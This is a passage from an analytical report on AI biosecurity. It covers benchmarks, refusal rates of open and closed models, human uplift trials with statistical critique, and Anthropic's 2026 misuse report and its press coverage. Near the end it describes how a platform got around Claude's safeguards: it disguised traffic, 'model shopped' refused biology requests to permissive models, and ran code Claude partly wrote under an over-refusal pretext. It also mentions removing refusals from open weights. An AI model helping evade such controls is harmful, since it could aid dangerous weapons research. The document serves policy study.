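A person would need to judge 74% of the statements correctly to score like the experts, and 90% to score like a recent model. Real questions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows how a moderate advantage in judgement can produce a very large advantage in the final score. The models still have an advantage, and the latest ones perform as well as teams of top virologists, according to Hindustan Times.

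A high score shows that a model can often diagnose a problem once somebody has described it accurately and listed the possible answers, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice the problem, describe it and carry out the remedy. The novices in the table used models, yet scored about half as high as the leading models did alone. Even in a written test, they evidently failed to pass on much of the information models could provide, though they may have used older models.

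A model that scores 60% still gets something wrong in 40% of its answers. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied Cold War weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. The test also can't separate help for an attacker from help for a vaccine researcher, because both benefit from the same troubleshooting.

Chinese open models did well on a related test, in which Reflection used 200 text-only questions about routine molecular biology laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, with the same scoring rule. Kimi K3 came first with 59.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 47.7%, both above the expert reference score of 33%. These models clearly know a lot about the subject, but Reflection cautions that the scores do not show whether a model would improve anyone's laboratory work.

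### BioTIER and the willingness to answer

SecureBio has also tested refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 542 prompts that 15 experts with doctorates wrote by hand. The researchers think models should refuse 398 of these prompts when a member of the general public sends them. Of those, 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and 149 concern research with notable potential for misuse. The other 144 are harmless, but many are deliberately similar to prompts that models should refuse.

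The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. A panel of three small language models judged whether each response contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A response that did so counted as an answer even if it included a warning.

| Model | Weights | Dangerous prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5, in May 2026 | Closed | 67.2% |
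| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | Under 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | Under 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 models | Closed | About 9–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 came out after Amodei's remark and refused less than any other model in the study, so his complaint about missing blocks still applied. But keeping weights closed does not guarantee strong refusals. Google's Gemini 2.5 models refused only slightly more, and even the four strictest Claude models answered up to 83% of the prompts on one dangerous subject, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons.

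A model that refuses more requests can also refuse harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. Nearly all of the harmless prompts it refused were on subjects close to harmful ones.

The researchers repeated the test on four closed models in July 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of dangerous prompts, up from 45.5% weeks earlier, apparently because Google had begun blocking requests at the service level. GPT-5.5 refused 52.3%, down from 67.2%. A hosted model's score therefore applies only to the service as it was when tested. Z.ai could add similar blocking to its own GLM-5.2 service, but not to downloaded copies of the model.

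The test also shows that one company's refusals achieve little when people can choose another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, and using six models raised the total only to 388. Marshall and colleagues call choosing another model when one refuses "model shopping", and it requires no technical skill.

BioTIER does not grade the accuracy of the answers, and its developers say it gives an upper limit on access to information. Suppose Model A answers 94 of 100 dangerous prompts but gets only 10 right, while Model B answers 40 and gets 30 right. A would score as far more permissive on BioTIER, although B gives three times as many correct answers. An attacker with B's weights could also remove its refusals and perhaps get correct answers to many of the other 60 prompts.

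SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the best safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open models are freely available. That seems right if the open models are about as capable in biology as the closed ones. BioTIER can't establish whether they are, so the argument depends on other tests.

### GLM-5.2 and RAND's study

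The non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2 and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on TechCrunch's account. SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it received.

Combining the two results makes the evaluation more informative than a refusal test alone, because a model that answers everything matters more if its answers are nearly as good as those of the leading closed models. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but dual-use tasks have legitimate purposes, so answering them isn't always a mistake. Nor does the result mean that the model never refuses. It refused a third of the time on BioTIER, which has many prompts about the most dangerous subjects.

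The headline also equates safety with refusals, although The Next Web notes that developers cannot enforce safeguards once people have downloaded a model. The comparison with Claude matters mainly for people who use both models without modifying them. An attacker with some technical skill would care much more about the capability result.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, attaches the same warning about downloaded copies to its jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2.

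In a more direct study of this problem, Steph Guerra and her team at RAND tested several open-weight models and tampered with them to remove their safeguards. Guerra told RAND's interviewer that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. She also thought many capable actors could obtain a highly capable open model and remove its refusals.

The second finding agrees with the Llama 2 work and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, so it is less surprising. The first is more important but harder to assess, because Guerra did not name the models or give any scores in the interview. "Quite comparable" could mean that the open models tied with the closed ones on a difficult laboratory test, or that both did well on an easy one.

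Guerra said it was "really hard" to test the whole path from a model to an attack, so researchers rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. She also thought that safeguards might stop a lone actor but would not by themselves slow down a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. A high refusal rate on a hosted model therefore mostly protects against people who lack the skill or resources to use anything else.

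### How far open models lag behind

People often use a general estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones to predict when open models will become dangerous. Researchers estimate the lag by taking the best open model and finding when a closed model first reached the same level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the lag at about four months. SecureBio uses the same figure in its argument about safeguards.

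How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on which skills researchers measure. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. It rated the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, in December 2025, and its cyber capabilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, in February 2026.

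The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber ability with both narrow tasks that test particular skills and long simulated attacks on whole networks. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both ways, and planned to do the same for Kimi K3. A model might be close to the frontier on the narrow tasks but fail partway through a long attack.

The general estimate could be too short for biology. A general score averages results from many subjects, so a developer can raise it by improving a model's programming skills without teaching it anything about viruses. A developer can also filter hazardous biology from the training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. The estimate could also be too long, because published virology papers are available to Chinese and American companies alike, and a developer that collects them carefully might catch up faster in biology than in other subjects.

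OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b suggests that the lag varies within biology too. The altered gpt-oss nearly matched o3, which OpenAI had released about four months before gpt-oss, on long written answers about biological threats. It was still well behind o3 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, which is closer to practical work.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best open model in Reflection's November 2026 comparison scored 56.4%, within the range that Hindustan Times had reported for leading models earlier that year. This rough comparison is consistent with open models lagging closed ones by several months, but the test conditions may have differed, and it doesn't show how much the closed models had improved by November.

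The length of the lag matters because developers of closed models already treat some of them as potentially dangerous. Marshall and colleagues write that Anthropic applied extra protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursuing known biological weapons. OpenAI likewise rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and chemistry. If open models are only four months behind in biology as well, people will soon be able to download a similar model without those protections.

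This forecast is reasonable, but both of its premises are uncertain, because the lag may be different in biology and the companies' ratings are partly precautionary. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025, they said they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. That uncertainty is a good reason for a company to add protections to its own service, but it is weaker evidence that an open model with the same scores would help somebody build a weapon.

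### What developers have not tested

Developers of open models could reduce much of this uncertainty, but few have. In RAND's May 2026 review, Paskov and colleagues argue that companies designed existing evaluation practices largely for closed models. Testing a model together with its filters and account checks is reasonable for a company that controls its service, but not for one that publishes weights.

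Only one of the 37 model families in the review met all four of its criteria for "proportional evaluation", and most met none. The review stops at April 2026, so it does not include GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Some developers may also have run tests without publishing the results.

In August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it did more testing and strengthened the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It delayed the weights because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws, not its knowledge of biology. The government evaluation of Kimi K3 also covered cyber skills.

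When nobody has tested whether an open model would help a person carry out biological work, alarmed readers can use refusal rates to judge the danger instead. DeepSeek's lack of blocks and GLM-5.2's lack of refusals are striking and easy to establish, and readers can easily take them as measurements of danger. The Next Web's headline and the headlines about a "failed" bioweapons test encouraged that interpretation.

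No published test has shown that DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi would enable a novice to make a weapon, but this offers little reassurance if nobody has run a test that could have shown it. Guerra's remark that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" is better evidence because Guerra has tested open models, but it is still one expert's overall judgement.

The missing tests also weaken claims about marginal risk, such as Reflection's for Beam. Reflection tested Beam and the other open models with their recommended settings, which measures their performance in normal use. But an attacker could fine-tune any of them, and some might improve more than others. Reflection's comparison would have understated the risk added by Beam's release if fine-tuning improved Beam much more than the other models, and overstated it if the others improved more.

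Testing the older models properly would therefore help researchers judge new ones, even though nobody can withdraw the copies already in circulation. In the most useful comparison, researchers would remove the refusals from the best available open models, give each the same further training and tools, and check whether people using them do better than people using internet search.

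## Trials with people: from written plans to the laboratory

No published trial appears to have compared people using an unrestricted open model with people using internet search alone. The closest evidence comes from closed models, and most of it concerns written work, such as attack plans and answers to test questions. A few researchers have tested novices in a laboratory, but only one of those trials was large. It recorded four successes in the group with AI models and five in the group without them.

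### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people who spent eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could work for up to 156 hours, over 39 four-hour sessions.

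The tasks modelled reverse genetics (making a virus from its genetic sequence) but used harmless materials. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out a procedure and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The model group could use everything that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, from 7 August, GPT-5. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Hong and colleagues do not report changing the refusals trained into the models themselves. For the internet group, the team blocked chatbots and the AI summaries above search results. This kept the comparison clean, but it gave the internet group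 less help than an ordinary browser now provides.

| Task | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids accurately | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing human cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| Cells, DNA and virus together | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages for most of these tasks are calculated from ratios and differences given in the paper. The last row shows the outcome that the team registered in advance as its main test.

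### Four successes against five

The 5.2% in the last row is four people out of 77, and the 6.6% is five out of 76. One more success in the model group would have made the two rates practically equal, and two more would have put it ahead. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points, nearly three times the observed difference of 1.4 points. A rough 95% interval runs from −9 to +6 points. Hong and colleagues use a method better suited to such small counts and get −9.9 to +6.9.

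They also report that people with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as people without, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If exactly 66 of every 1,000 novices would succeed with the internet alone, that interval allows for about 16 to 173 successes per 1,000 with models. The trial can't rule out the low end, which would mean that wrong answers from chatbots do real damage to a beginner's work, or the high end, which would mean that models more than double the number of people who finish.

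Only a very large effect would have passed the trial's own test. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, about two and a half times the internet group's rate.

The team had planned for a much easier workflow. Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists, and it depends on how many people succeed as well as how many take part. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, with 90% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level, is

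n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates. The team expected 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The formula gives 72 people per group for those rates, close to the 75 that the team chose. But to detect a doubling from the 6.6% that actually occurred, it would have needed about 350 per group.

Experts and experienced forecasters had also been too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. The team calculated that the finished trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Because the trial would usually miss a doubling, a null result offers little reassurance.

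Transformer reported that 5–7% of participants in each group had completed the three core tasks and that the models "didn't significantly help". That is statistically correct, but many readers will take "not significantly" to mean "not much", and the article did not give the interval. It also described the comparison as a model versus the internet, when the model group had both. Hong and colleagues are more careful, but their statement that the models "did not substantially increase" completion is still too strong for a result based on four completions in one group and five in the other.

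### The estimate of 1.4

The other results suggest a benefit. The model group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded at this task with models and 40 of 64 without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result needs some caution because excluding people who dropped out partly undoes the randomisation. The team also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125, which this result misses. But the model group also needed fewer attempts and succeeded about six days earlier on average, so the benefit for this task is probably real.

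After seeing the results, the team combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which started from weak assumptions about the likely size of the effect and updated them with the data. Estimates for tasks with few successes drew partly on data from tasks with many. The model estimated that access to AI makes a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

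The same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, although fewer people in the AI group had actually completed them. The estimate can differ from the raw count because there were only nine successes, so the other results dominate it. Its reliability depends on whether help with growing cells is evidence of help with assembling DNA, where the AI models were often wrong.

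Multiplying the 1.42 by itself for each step of a workflow would be a misuse. It would suggest that AI nearly triples the chance of finishing three tasks (1.42³ ≈ 2.9), but the statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks was less than half that. Hong and colleagues say the interval's upper end probably rules out gains above 2.6 times. That limit applies to an average novice using mid-2025 models, and it depends on pooling the tasks.

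The model group was also further along at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. They are better evidence that models help people get started than that they help people finish. With more than eight weeks, a person might turn an early lead into a finished product or get stuck at the same point as everyone else.

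### Ten novices at Los Alamos

An earlier laboratory study had the opposite problem, because its task was fairly easy. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1. All ten had to insert a gene into harmless bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The procedure took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

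| | Internet only | o1 and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Seven of the ten people finished. If o1 had made no difference, at least four of those seven would still have been in the o1 group half the time, by chance. The larger gap at the first attempt would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the internet group had help beyond the internet.

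Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the size of any effect. They argue that such studies should describe how people use a model and where it fails them, rather than seek statistical significance. In preparatory sessions, they tried a version of ChatGPT with vision and speech, but its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. The text-based o1 with its research mode seemed to solve that problem, but its long answers slowed people down. Such observations can help a developer decide what to fix or restrict, but they don't show how many more people would succeed with a model's help, which a government would want to know before deciding on a release.

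### Larger gains on paper

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study by the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found far bigger effects with much the same models. "In silico" means on a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered test questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with programming experience worked on longer computer tasks, each person either with models or without.

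On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%. On a test about human pathogens, the novices went from 10.4% to 41.3%. These are large gains, but they come from only ten people answering many questions. Some participants had also worked on evaluating language models before, so they may have been better than an ordinary beginner at getting useful answers.

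The headline result was that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times as high. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, or an accuracy of about 18%, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. The exaggeration is modest here, but it would be much worse on an easier test. If people already scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise their score to 81%, which is less than twice as high.

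Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, where participants scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which left little to search for. This fits the idea that models help partly by finding the right source, which matters less when people already have it. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

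The study also reports that 89.6% of participants with models had little difficulty getting round safeguards, but its main text states only that these participants gave no indication of difficulty. Some may never have met a safeguard, for example if they asked a troubleshooting question and the model answered it.

In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Anthropic reported that the plans written with Claude scored 2.53 times as high as those written without it.

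The 2.53 figure is the ratio of the two groups' average scores. It doesn't measure how many more weapons people could make with Claude, and nobody in the trial made anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control group averages 20 points out of 100 and the Claude group averages 50.6, which gives a ratio of 2.53. If a working plan needs every critical step, it is possible that neither group produced one.

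In small groups, one person's score can also change such a ratio substantially. In the invented example, if one of the ten people in the control group had scored 80 instead of 20, the control average would rise to 26 and the ratio would fall to 1.95.

Anthropic has a good reason for running such trials. It argues on its research pages that a quiz can't show whether knowledge is useful in practice, and that a fair test compares a model with the most accessible alternative, the internet. The trial made that comparison, and it is much better evidence than Anthropic's earlier unpublished testing. But it measured help with planning, and the company treated the results as grounds for caution. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step, as quoted by Epoch AI.

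Press reports conveyed this caution unevenly. Perrigo (2025), writing in *TIME*, accurately reported a worry, opening with a warning from Anthropic's chief scientist that the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists create biological weapons. The full headline of Alfaro's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* went further and described AI models creating biological weapons themselves. The Stack reported both that experts in separate Anthropic tests saw substantially more risk in parts of the path to a weapon and that the models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

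The Amazon study of 527 people, with about 45 in each group for biology, found no material uplift in biological planning. Gupta and colleagues used a strict standard for calling an uplift material, while Anthropic's 2.53 is a ratio of averages with no such standard applied, so both results could be right. The studies also used different models, participants and scoring. Amazon's biological scenario gave a lone attacker $7,500. Plans written with a model had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon at all, by the lower of the expert panels' two averages.

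Researchers also sometimes misdescribe each other's trials. Gupta and colleagues write that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had no control groups or randomisation, but the study they cite, OpenAI's 2024 trial, had both.

### Why the bench is different

Novices in the Scale AI study and in the laboratory trial used models of the same generation, and in several cases the same models. Differences in the tasks and the people, rather than better models, must therefore be the main reason the gains were so large on written tasks and so uncertain in the laboratory.

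A written test describes a fault that an expert has already noticed, while a beginner in the laboratory has to notice and describe it alone. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners also can't tell which answers are wrong or what to ask next, and the study's records support this. In the DNA task, people with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group but got the correct ones at a similar rate. The models had frequently given them wrong sequences and reagents.

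Some of what beginners need is also hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because videos show how to do the work by hand and what healthy cells look like. Model users became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

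A written test also gives partial credit, whereas a laboratory sequence fails if any one task fails. Only 12 of the 77 people with models completed the DNA task, so at most 12 could have completed the whole sequence, however many learned to grow cells. A model that helps with the easier steps but not the hardest one may raise a plan's score considerably without increasing the number of finished products.

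Written tests can also underestimate what people can do, because they don't let people learn from failed experiments. In the laboratory, participants could try again for weeks. More than half the internet group learned to grow human cells without a teacher or a chatbot, although the researchers had expected this task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. That result is a little alarming, because it means that one supposed barrier was lower than expected even without AI.

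Practice with the models might have narrowed the gap, but the evidence is mixed. All participants received four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. In the model group, 40% never uploaded an image, though a photograph may be the easiest way for a beginner to show what has gone wrong. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at growing cells. In the Scale AI study, however, models working alone often outperformed novices using them.

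### What this implies for open models

Neither laboratory study used an open-weight model, so any conclusion about open models is an inference. Hong and colleagues tested closed models from mid-2025 with their filters switched off, so they were closer to downloaded models than to an ordinary commercial service. Open models have improved since. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the trial. A novice with a good open model in late 2026 could therefore probably get at least as much help as the participants in Cambridge did, without a company monitoring their use.

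If that is right, the trial roughly indicates that such a person would probably gain a modest amount from the open models now in circulation, though the gain could be much smaller or larger. This is mildly reassuring about beginners working alone, but it provides little evidence about what the next models will add.

The inference has weak points. Overall capability is an imperfect measure of skill in biology, and OpenAI's results for gpt-oss varied widely even between biology tests. Participants could also switch between the best models of three companies and show them photographs. A single open model might be worse at reading an image of a cell culture, in which case the trial would overstate how much that model helps.

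The result could as easily understate the risk. An attacker can fine-tune an open model on laboratory protocols, connect it to specialised biological tools and remove any refusals that the trial left in place. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They mention newer biology systems that make fewer of the sequence-analysis errors that held their participants back.

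Developers of open models could have replaced this inference with data. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for Anthropic but none for DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Reflection's small 2026 study of Beam involved people, but it compared two open models on written tasks and had no group using only the internet.

### What no trial has tested

The published laboratory trials cover models only up to 2025. Newer models have been tested in written trials, including Amazon's, but nobody has reported whether they help beginners in the laboratory. The results of Hong and colleagues' trial can't simply be scaled up for newer models, because a model that stopped making mistakes with DNA sequences might get participants past the step where most of them failed. The overall gain could then be much larger than the improvement on any single task.

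The trials also covered only part of the work. The team in Cambridge supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one process. A real attacker would have to obtain the equipment, often without attracting attention, and would have no inventory to choose from. But they could also work in a group and for longer than eight weeks, conditions that neither study tested.

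The largest gap in the evidence is that no published trial has measured how much models help people with laboratory skills at the bench, whether they are trained biologists or have only a year or two of experience. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. A trained person can more easily recognise a wrong answer and work out what to ask next. OpenAI's 2024 trial suggested, but did not establish, that experts gained more than students on written tasks.

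A trial with experts would need a different design. Most trained biologists could grow the cells and assemble the DNA with or without a model, so counting successes would show no difference even if the model halved the work. Researchers would have to measure time and failed attempts, or set a task that experts usually fail. But such a task may be too close to real weapons work to run safely.

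## Two bioweapons headlines of September 2026

Some evidence of how trained biologists use models comes from real use rather than trials. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude, its closed model, for research that could also serve a weapons programme. Later that month, the BBC reported that a security firm, Mindgard, had got two of Moonshot's Kimi models to discuss biological weapons. Headlines about both stories often overstated the findings, and some outlets treated the Kimi story as a warning about open weights.

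### Five cases from a monitored service

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, surveillance and fraud. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, not typical ones. In the biology section it left out the scientists' names, institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

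| Research | What Claude did | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Edited material about the research | Blocked an earlier request for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit text | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the scientist used weaker ones |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
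| Venom molecules, with painkillers as one goal | Helped build a catalogue and a design tool | Largely let it through |
| Redesigned toxins | Helped with the projects and wrote progress reports | Largely let it through |

Anthropic estimated the size of Claude's contribution only in the bird flu case. The scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical, and that a more capable model would have helped much more.

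Claude seems to have contributed most to the orthopoxvirus grant application. A customer of a service that resold access to Claude had Opus 5, a much stronger model, write the whole application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The filters let it pass because the proposal openly aimed to weaken the virus, although Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help somebody preserve or strengthen it. Writing the application in an hour saved time on paperwork, but Anthropic doesn't report that anyone's laboratory work went faster.

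The people in the five cases were already working scientists, and Anthropic could not observe what they would have done without Claude, so the cases have no baseline. The orthopoxvirus researcher might have written the same proposal unaided in a few weeks, or with an open model in an afternoon. Unlike a trial with recruited volunteers, the cases are good evidence that trained scientists want this kind of help, but they reveal little about how much difference it makes.

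### What Anthropic could say about intent

Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm," but it did have reasons for suspicion. The chikungunya work was to take place at a military research institute, and the scientist who redesigned toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The users also hid their locations, but this is weak evidence of a weapons programme, because scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to do that to use Claude at all. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

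A scientist with innocent aims can still be working for a dangerous programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of people, most of whom assumed their research was basic or defensive. This is a good reason not to take a stated purpose at face value. But the same reasoning makes a suspicion of weapons work almost impossible to disprove, since vaccine research can look the same whether or not someone higher up plans to use it for weapons.

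Anthropic did establish that the users had broken its rules on access. In the venom and toxin cases, the only reason it gives for the bans is a breach of its regional restrictions. It describes the five cases as evidence of state-linked researchers routinely getting round its controls to do research that could have harmful uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

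### "Caught scientists"

Several outlets wrote as though the purpose of the research were known. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes "five case studies of Anthropic's models being used to develop biological weapons", though it also quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, calling the situation "incredibly nuanced". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* likewise reports that researchers had used the models to develop weapons, and calls this the industry's first known admission of an overlap between AI misuse and weapons development. Anthropic had claimed only that, to its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse.

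Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, made two further mistakes about how the safeguards worked. Leong wrote that after Claude refused a user, that person used VPNs, which disguise a person's location, to query less restricted models. In Anthropic's account, the developer of a platform for researchers had automated the switch to other models, and disguised the platform's traffic to get around the regional blocks. Leong also wrote that Anthropic had deliberately restricted suspicious accounts to older models, which would mean that the company knew about the accounts and kept serving them. In fact, the bird flu scientist had ended up on weaker models because filters blocked the work on stronger ones.

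Other outlets reported the uncertainty. An Australian reprint of Volz's New York Times article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, had a subheading saying that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate, but the article's first sentence refers to "potential plots". Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* was more exact, describing research that "could potentially aid" weapons development.

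Some careful articles still got details wrong. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* attributes "potentially concerning activity" to all of the roughly 35 research efforts, although Anthropic had called most of them ordinary. The article also quotes Anthropic's statement that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" in the middle of its account of the biology cases, but that statement is about hacking. The people in the biology cases were trained scientists, so the cases are not evidence that beginners can now do such work.

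CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) includes "possible" in its headline and quotes Anthropic as saying that the scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* omits "possible" from its headline, but the article reports that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist pursuing an outright nefarious purpose.

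Anthropic's own wording encouraged the harsher reports. Its report opens with the statement that "threat actors tried to use Claude for malicious activity", and lists biological misuse among seven areas of harm. The sentence about not asserting intent comes only after long chapters on spies and criminals. The Associated Press followed the opening fairly closely when it wrote, in a story carried by WDBO, that Anthropic had blocked "bad actors".

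Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, gave a physician's view on the day of publication. She asked whether Anthropic had caught a bioweapons programme, and pointed to gaps in the rules on AI safety, DNA screening and risky research. Her main complaint was that Anthropic had acted voluntarily and no law protected the public if a company chose not to. This argument holds whatever the scientists intended. But her subtitle calls the cases "five concerning chats", which greatly understates their scale. The bird flu case alone involved thousands of messages, and the platform in the chikungunya case served dozens of researchers.

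### What the cases imply for open models

Anthropic could describe these cases because the users' requests passed through systems it could monitor. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team's methods, its investigators find suspicious activity through detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. If the same scientists had run an open model on their own computers, no developer could have inspected their requests.

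One of the surveillance cases in the September report shows the difference. A consultant used Claude to help build a system for monitoring mobile phones for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system runs on the customer's premises with a local language model. Anthropic banned the consultant's account and acknowledges that the ban did not affect the system already in use.

Monitoring a closed service was also less effective than "blocked" and "disrupted" suggest. The platform in the chikungunya case passed requests through a service that keeps no record of their content. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May, the operator returned within days, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through similar services. In the venom and toxin cases, the filters let the work through because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons. Because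 the weights were closed, Anthropic had a chance to notice these users and make their work harder, but it could not reliably keep them out.

The platform's operator also automated what SecureBio's researchers call model shopping. The software sent more permissive models the biology requests that Claude would refuse. Before deploying it, the developer ran a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developer had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Customers whose requests Claude would have refused therefore got an answer from another model, perhaps a worse one.

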